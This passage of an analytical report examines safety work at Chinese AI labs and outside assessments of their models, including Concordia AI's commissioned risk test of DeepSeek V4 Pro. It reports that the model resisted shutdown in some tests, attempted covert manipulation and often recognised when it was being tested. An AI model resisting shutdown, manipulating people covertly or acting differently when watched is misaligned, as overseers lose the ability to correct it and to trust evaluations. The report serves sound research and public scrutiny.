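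Zhipu describes this ability as emergent and says it developed faster than expected as training increased. But Axios reported that the company had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both can be true if Zhipu aimed for some improvement and got more than it planned. In that case, Zhipu was partly responsible for the surprise, and testing for dangerous capabilities during training would have been more useful than testing at the end.

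The names of the people who reviewed GLM-5.3 are not public. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) refers only to vetted security partners, and the model card has no safety evaluation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the reviewers tested, whether they found a serious problem, or whether they could have extended the delay.

Two weeks can still help defenders. Zhipu says its models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and maintainers can repair some of them before attackers get the same tool. Open models can also help defenders directly. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests. But once the weights are public, attackers have them permanently too, and Zhipu accepts that it cannot control how people modify or use them. Hugging Face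 has since counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month.

Author lists are one clue to who does the technical safety work. Zhipu's 2026 report on GLM-5, the model family's main technical paper, lists Minlie Huang near the end, shortly before Tang. A Tsinghua professor of that name has published widely on safety testing, including SafetyBench, a 2023 set of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions. This is probably the same person, since Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua. But the list has well over a hundred names and does not give their roles.

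Zhipu's listing in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 made its directors legally answerable for the accuracy of its prospectus, including anything in it about safety. In *AI Safety in China #25*, Concordia AI welcomed the disclosures by Zhipu and MiniMax as a new way to see how Chinese developers present their safety work. But companies write these documents to warn investors about financial risks, so they are a better guide to legal exposure than to research priorities.

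### Moonshot

Yang Zhilin has treated the risks of advanced AI as real but worth taking. He spoke on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua hosted, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. In the transcript that circulated afterwards, Yang described asking Moonshot's model, Kimi, whether people should keep developing AI that might threaten them. Kimi answered that giving up would mean accepting a limit on human civilisation, and Yang presented this answer with approval. This is thin as a safety policy because it leaves open which risks Moonshot would refuse to take.

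Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October 2026, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to the company's explanation, summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's ability to exploit software flaws had kept rising with further training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept ordinary coding work.

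Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released K3.1 Pro with a similar version that had kept the security data. Each had three attempts per task to turn a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel into a working attack. The version with the security data succeeded on 90.5 percent of tasks, and K3.1 Pro succeeded on 81.0 percent.

The restricted model therefore failed about twice as often, but it was still good at carrying out attacks, and better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Removing data does have the advantage of being harder to reverse than training a model to refuse. Users of an open-weight model can often undo refusals with a little extra training, while restoring missing skills takes suitable data and more work. But the restricted model still succeeded 81 percent of the time, so few attackers would need to restore those skills.

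Moonshot bases its justification on a comparison with other models. It says it aims not to release open weights that raise the overall limit of cyber capability, and that closed models released at least three months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro. It adds that open models let more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. Staff can use the comparison to decide when to hold a model back, but Moonshot's limit also rises whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

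Regulation may have influenced the decision. A week before the launch, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting the export of tools for discovering vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot must have begun removing data well before then, but it may have anticipated the rules. The company did not say who made the decision or who ran the comparison. Someone at Moonshot evidently had the authority to weaken one of a flagship model's capabilities, and there is no public evidence that anyone at most other Chinese labs does.

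### MiniMax

Yan Junjie has spoken about alignment mainly as a reason AI will not become a monopoly. In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he argued that several kinds of model will survive because companies align them to different goals, making one a reliable programmer and another a good conversationalist. Alignment in this sense is close to product design. He also expected AGI to arrive and serve ordinary people, but said much less about the possibility of a model pursuing goals nobody chose.

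His emphasis makes sense given MiniMax's products. Alongside its general models, the company runs companion apps, Xingye in China and Talkie abroad, where users have long conversations with invented characters. The July 2026 rules on human-like services cover such apps, and complying with them requires far more than a keyword filter.

A 15-year-old who claims to be an adult might spend every evening with a virtual boyfriend. MiniMax is not allowed to offer minors such a partner, so it needs to estimate users' ages from their behaviour and move minors' accounts to a restricted mode. If the user then mentions suicide, someone has to decide whether to contact a parent. Users also create many of the characters. A character can pass review with a harmless description and become sexual or manipulative after 200 messages, so moderators have to check conversations as well as profiles. Checking conversations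 conflicts with users' privacy.

The hardest decision, whether to make every character less absorbing, belongs to Yan. Characters that users find difficult to leave are good for the business, but the rules treat emotional dependence as a harm. A moderation team can remove an illegal character with little effect on revenue. Making all of them less absorbing would cost the company money, and probably only the chief executive could order it.

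MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, and its directors are responsible for its prospectus, as Zhipu's are for theirs. Outside shareholders have little power to demand more than that, because Yan's shares carry extra votes that give him control with less than a quarter of the shares. Even Alibaba, the largest outside shareholder with 12.6 percent, could not outvote him on whether to delay a model or close a companion app.

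## What outside assessments show about the labs' safety work

Most of the six labs disclose little about their safety staff, so outsiders try to judge the work by testing the models or by counting and grading what the companies publish. These methods give some idea of how much safety work there is, but don't reveal who did it.

### Concordia AI as assessor and adviser

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation led by Brian Tse, has published on Chinese AI safety since at least 2023. It does research, holds expert forums, advises on policy and tests models. It also offers consulting, and DeepSeek has paid it for an assessment, so it sometimes judges companies that are or might become its clients. It is unclear how much of its income comes from AI developers. An assessor that hopes for more work has a reason to be tactful, even if its contract stops the client from changing a finding.

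Concordia began its series of reports on AI safety in China in October 2023. The second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), collected papers on the safety of frontier models and identified each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the work. It counted a research group as "key" if at least one member was among them on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, compared with 13 under the first edition's looser rule. The number of papers still grew, from an average of 6 a month to nearly 15.

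Most of the 11 groups were at universities. ByteDance's Responsible AI team joined the list that year, with papers on watermarking and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model). But according to a note to one chart, the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States, so the team's publications are poor evidence of how many safety researchers ByteDance had in China in 2024.

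Concordia also credited Huang Minlie with leading the relevant work at two Tsinghua groups. He is probably the Minlie Huang listed on Zhipu's GLM-5 paper, so some of Zhipu's safety expertise may come from the university. Counting papers favours academics, because it would leave out an engineer who spends a year attacking unreleased models and publishes nothing.

In 2024 Concordia AI found that China's industry associations worked mainly on content and data security. Two years later, contributors to Asia Society's account of the Shanghai conference still found that Chinese labs generally treated safety as a matter of compliance, and argued that a shortage of computing power left the labs less for testing. Concordia released the latest edition of its report, with an interactive website, on 14 July 2026 and launched version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Monitor five days later.

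The monitor repeats its tests on successive models, so it can show trends that a single assessment would miss. Concordia gives each model a risk index in each of several areas. The index rises with the model's dangerous abilities and falls as its safeguards improve. Of two models that are equally good at hacking, the one that refuses more malicious requests gets the lower index. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models could therefore have consistently low indices in an early report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, despite being among the most capable. A low index is weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model, since users can often undo its refusals.

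That early report covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The highest index in each area had risen over the previous year, by 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. In cyber offence, however, the indices for models from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax jumped early and then declined. Better safeguards are a likely reason for the decline, but the index alone cannot establish this because it combines ability and safeguards.

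In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Only the safeguards against misuse count in the filing's tests. In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had introduced a new version of its monitor less than a month earlier, so these figures may not be comparable with older ones.

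### The commissioned test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess the August version of its flagship model, V4 Pro, and Concordia published the assessment on 26 November 2026. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. They agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia is the only source for these terms. DeepSeek did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment, as Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

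The assessment covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared V4 Pro with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. The main misuse concerns were cyberattacks and biology. V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit flaws but could not carry out a complete cyberattack alone, and it beat human baselines on some biology tests.

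Concordia AI found the August version much safer than the April one. It was more reluctant to persuade people on harmful topics, though still clearly less reluctant than the other models, and its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot. On loss of control, it had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. However, it resisted shutdown in 40 percent of the relevant tests without guardrails and in 12 percent with them.

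Much of the model's safety depended on those guardrails. When testers adapted their attacks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points. As with R1, people who download the weights do not get the guardrails. According to Stan, the American research group FAR.AI had raised a similar concern before Concordia did, calling V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

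Concordia's staff tested the model by sending it requests and studying its responses. This can reveal bad behaviour but gives little insight into how training produced that behaviour or whether an untested request would bring out something worse. The model also often recognised that it was being tested, particularly on two well-known benchmarks, one of them about shutdown. The shutdown result is therefore hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or may treat the situation as fiction and resist a shutdown it would otherwise accept.

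Five Concordia staff members wrote the assessment. Concordia published it about three months after the August version became available, so the published findings could not have informed the decision to release that version. They could still influence the next model if someone at DeepSeek has the job of acting on them, but DeepSeek has not publicly named anyone responsible for doing so.

A month earlier, another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, had run 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without a commission, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun, whose core members come from Tsinghua, found the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several respects. The model still tended to resist shutdown in some tests, but rarely when explicitly told to allow it. Fangcun said it had received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek.

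Fangcun was therefore more independent of DeepSeek than Concordia was, but it also had to work from outside the company, and the model it tested often seemed to recognise tests too. The two groups examined different models, so their rates of resistance are not directly comparable. Still, Concordia, which was paid, and Fangcun, which was not, both found better safety overall and a remaining problem with shutdown. This makes it less likely that the fee shaped Concordia's conclusion.

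### Safety results for 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 to see how often the companies publish any safety results. The nine are the six labs plus Tencent, Baidu and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters story and gives the main figures.

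| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result that matches the specific model | 31 | 3.6 percent |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1 percent |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9 percent |

The 31 releases include these 9, and the other 22 got a result only after launch. By subtraction, another 13 releases had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

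The 3.6 percent figure is the share of releases for which outsiders can look up the model's safety results at all. The 1.1 percent figure is the share for which they could do so when the model came out, when a hospital or bank might be deciding whether to use it. DeepSeek's R1 illustrates the difference, since its detailed safety evaluation came out eight months after the model. People often confuse the two figures. Thorbecke, for example, wrote that 3.6 percent of releases "were accompanied by" a published safety report, but that wording fits the 1.1 percent figure better.

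Neither figure is the share of models that the companies tested, because a developer can test a model before launch and publish the results months later or never. A company can also pass the filing's tests without publishing its scores. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, also tests models. In July 2025 it assessed 15 from DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu, but most of the results it published were anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so SemiAnalysis could not have matched those scores to releases.

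Counting every release also makes the record look worse. A small specialised model counts as much as a flagship, and a company that releases one model in eight sizes may add eight to the total. The count goes back to 2021, before most developers anywhere published such results. The share of 2026 flagships with results at launch would be more useful for judging today's safety teams.

But a private test is of limited use outside the company, because customers cannot tell whether it covered cyberattacks or only banned political content, and researchers cannot repeat it. The lab also cannot expect credit for work it keeps secret.

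Tencent gave a fuller account of its Hy4 model in November 2026, when it published an 81-page system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Thorbecke describes Tencent as the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in a system card. Two safety firms, Fangcun and Alice, carried out the evaluations before Hy4's release, according to Stan.

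This gives Tencent an advantage over DeepSeek, because results that arrive before a launch can still delay it. It also gives readers more information than Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3. However, Fangcun had a working relationship with Tencent that it did not have with DeepSeek. Developers that give testers early access usually get some say over what the testers examine and when, which can make an assessor less independent.

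### The AI Safety Index and its Chinese grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies rather than individual models. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They graded three of the Chinese labs but not ByteDance, Moonshot or MiniMax. Anthropic, which had the highest overall grade, is included here for comparison.

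| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, gave Zhipu and DeepSeek a D each and Alibaba a D-. It noted promising steps at some companies below the top three, where all three Chinese firms ranked. The lower July grades use evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights, DeepSeek published the findings of Concordia's tests, and ByteDance set up its department.

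The institute also sent the companies 35 questions, nine of them about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Zhipu was the only Chinese firm to reply. The reviewers called it more transparent than its Chinese peers and said it had some useful arrangements for responding to incidents, but they found no clear governance structure and no channel for whistleblowers. Although Alibaba did not reply, the reviewers described its safety work as having two layers, with the Qwen team handling the model and Alibaba's security team working alongside it. This fits the division of labour described earlier.

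Several indicators in such an index tend to favor Western habits of disclosure, which is one objection to it. Companies can gain credit for reporting to a G7 process and signing the European Union's code of practice, but a firm with mostly Chinese customers has little reason to do either. Chinese labs also give some of their safety evidence to regulators, while American labs are more used to publishing theirs.

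The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for this. Its reviewers receive a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area, including binding laws, technical standards and drafts, and can decide how much weight to give each indicator. One of the seven reviewers is Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The reviewers also seem to have given credit for regulation, since they wrote that the ratings of Zhipu and Alibaba largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than leadership by the companies. Mistral, a French company, came last, which suggests that familiarity with Western disclosure isn't enough for a good grade.

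The correction is only partial. Zhipu and Alibaba did best on current harms, where both beat Meta and much of the evidence comes from benchmarks that outsiders can run. They failed on risk assessment, where reviewers depend much more on what a company reveals about its internal tests. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Zhipu's F for risk assessment therefore means that it gave the reviewers little evidence of testing for dangerous capabilities, and it may have done more testing than they could see.

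The objection is weaker for governance, because a Chinese lab could publish a whistleblowing policy or name the person who can stop a release without revealing any test results.
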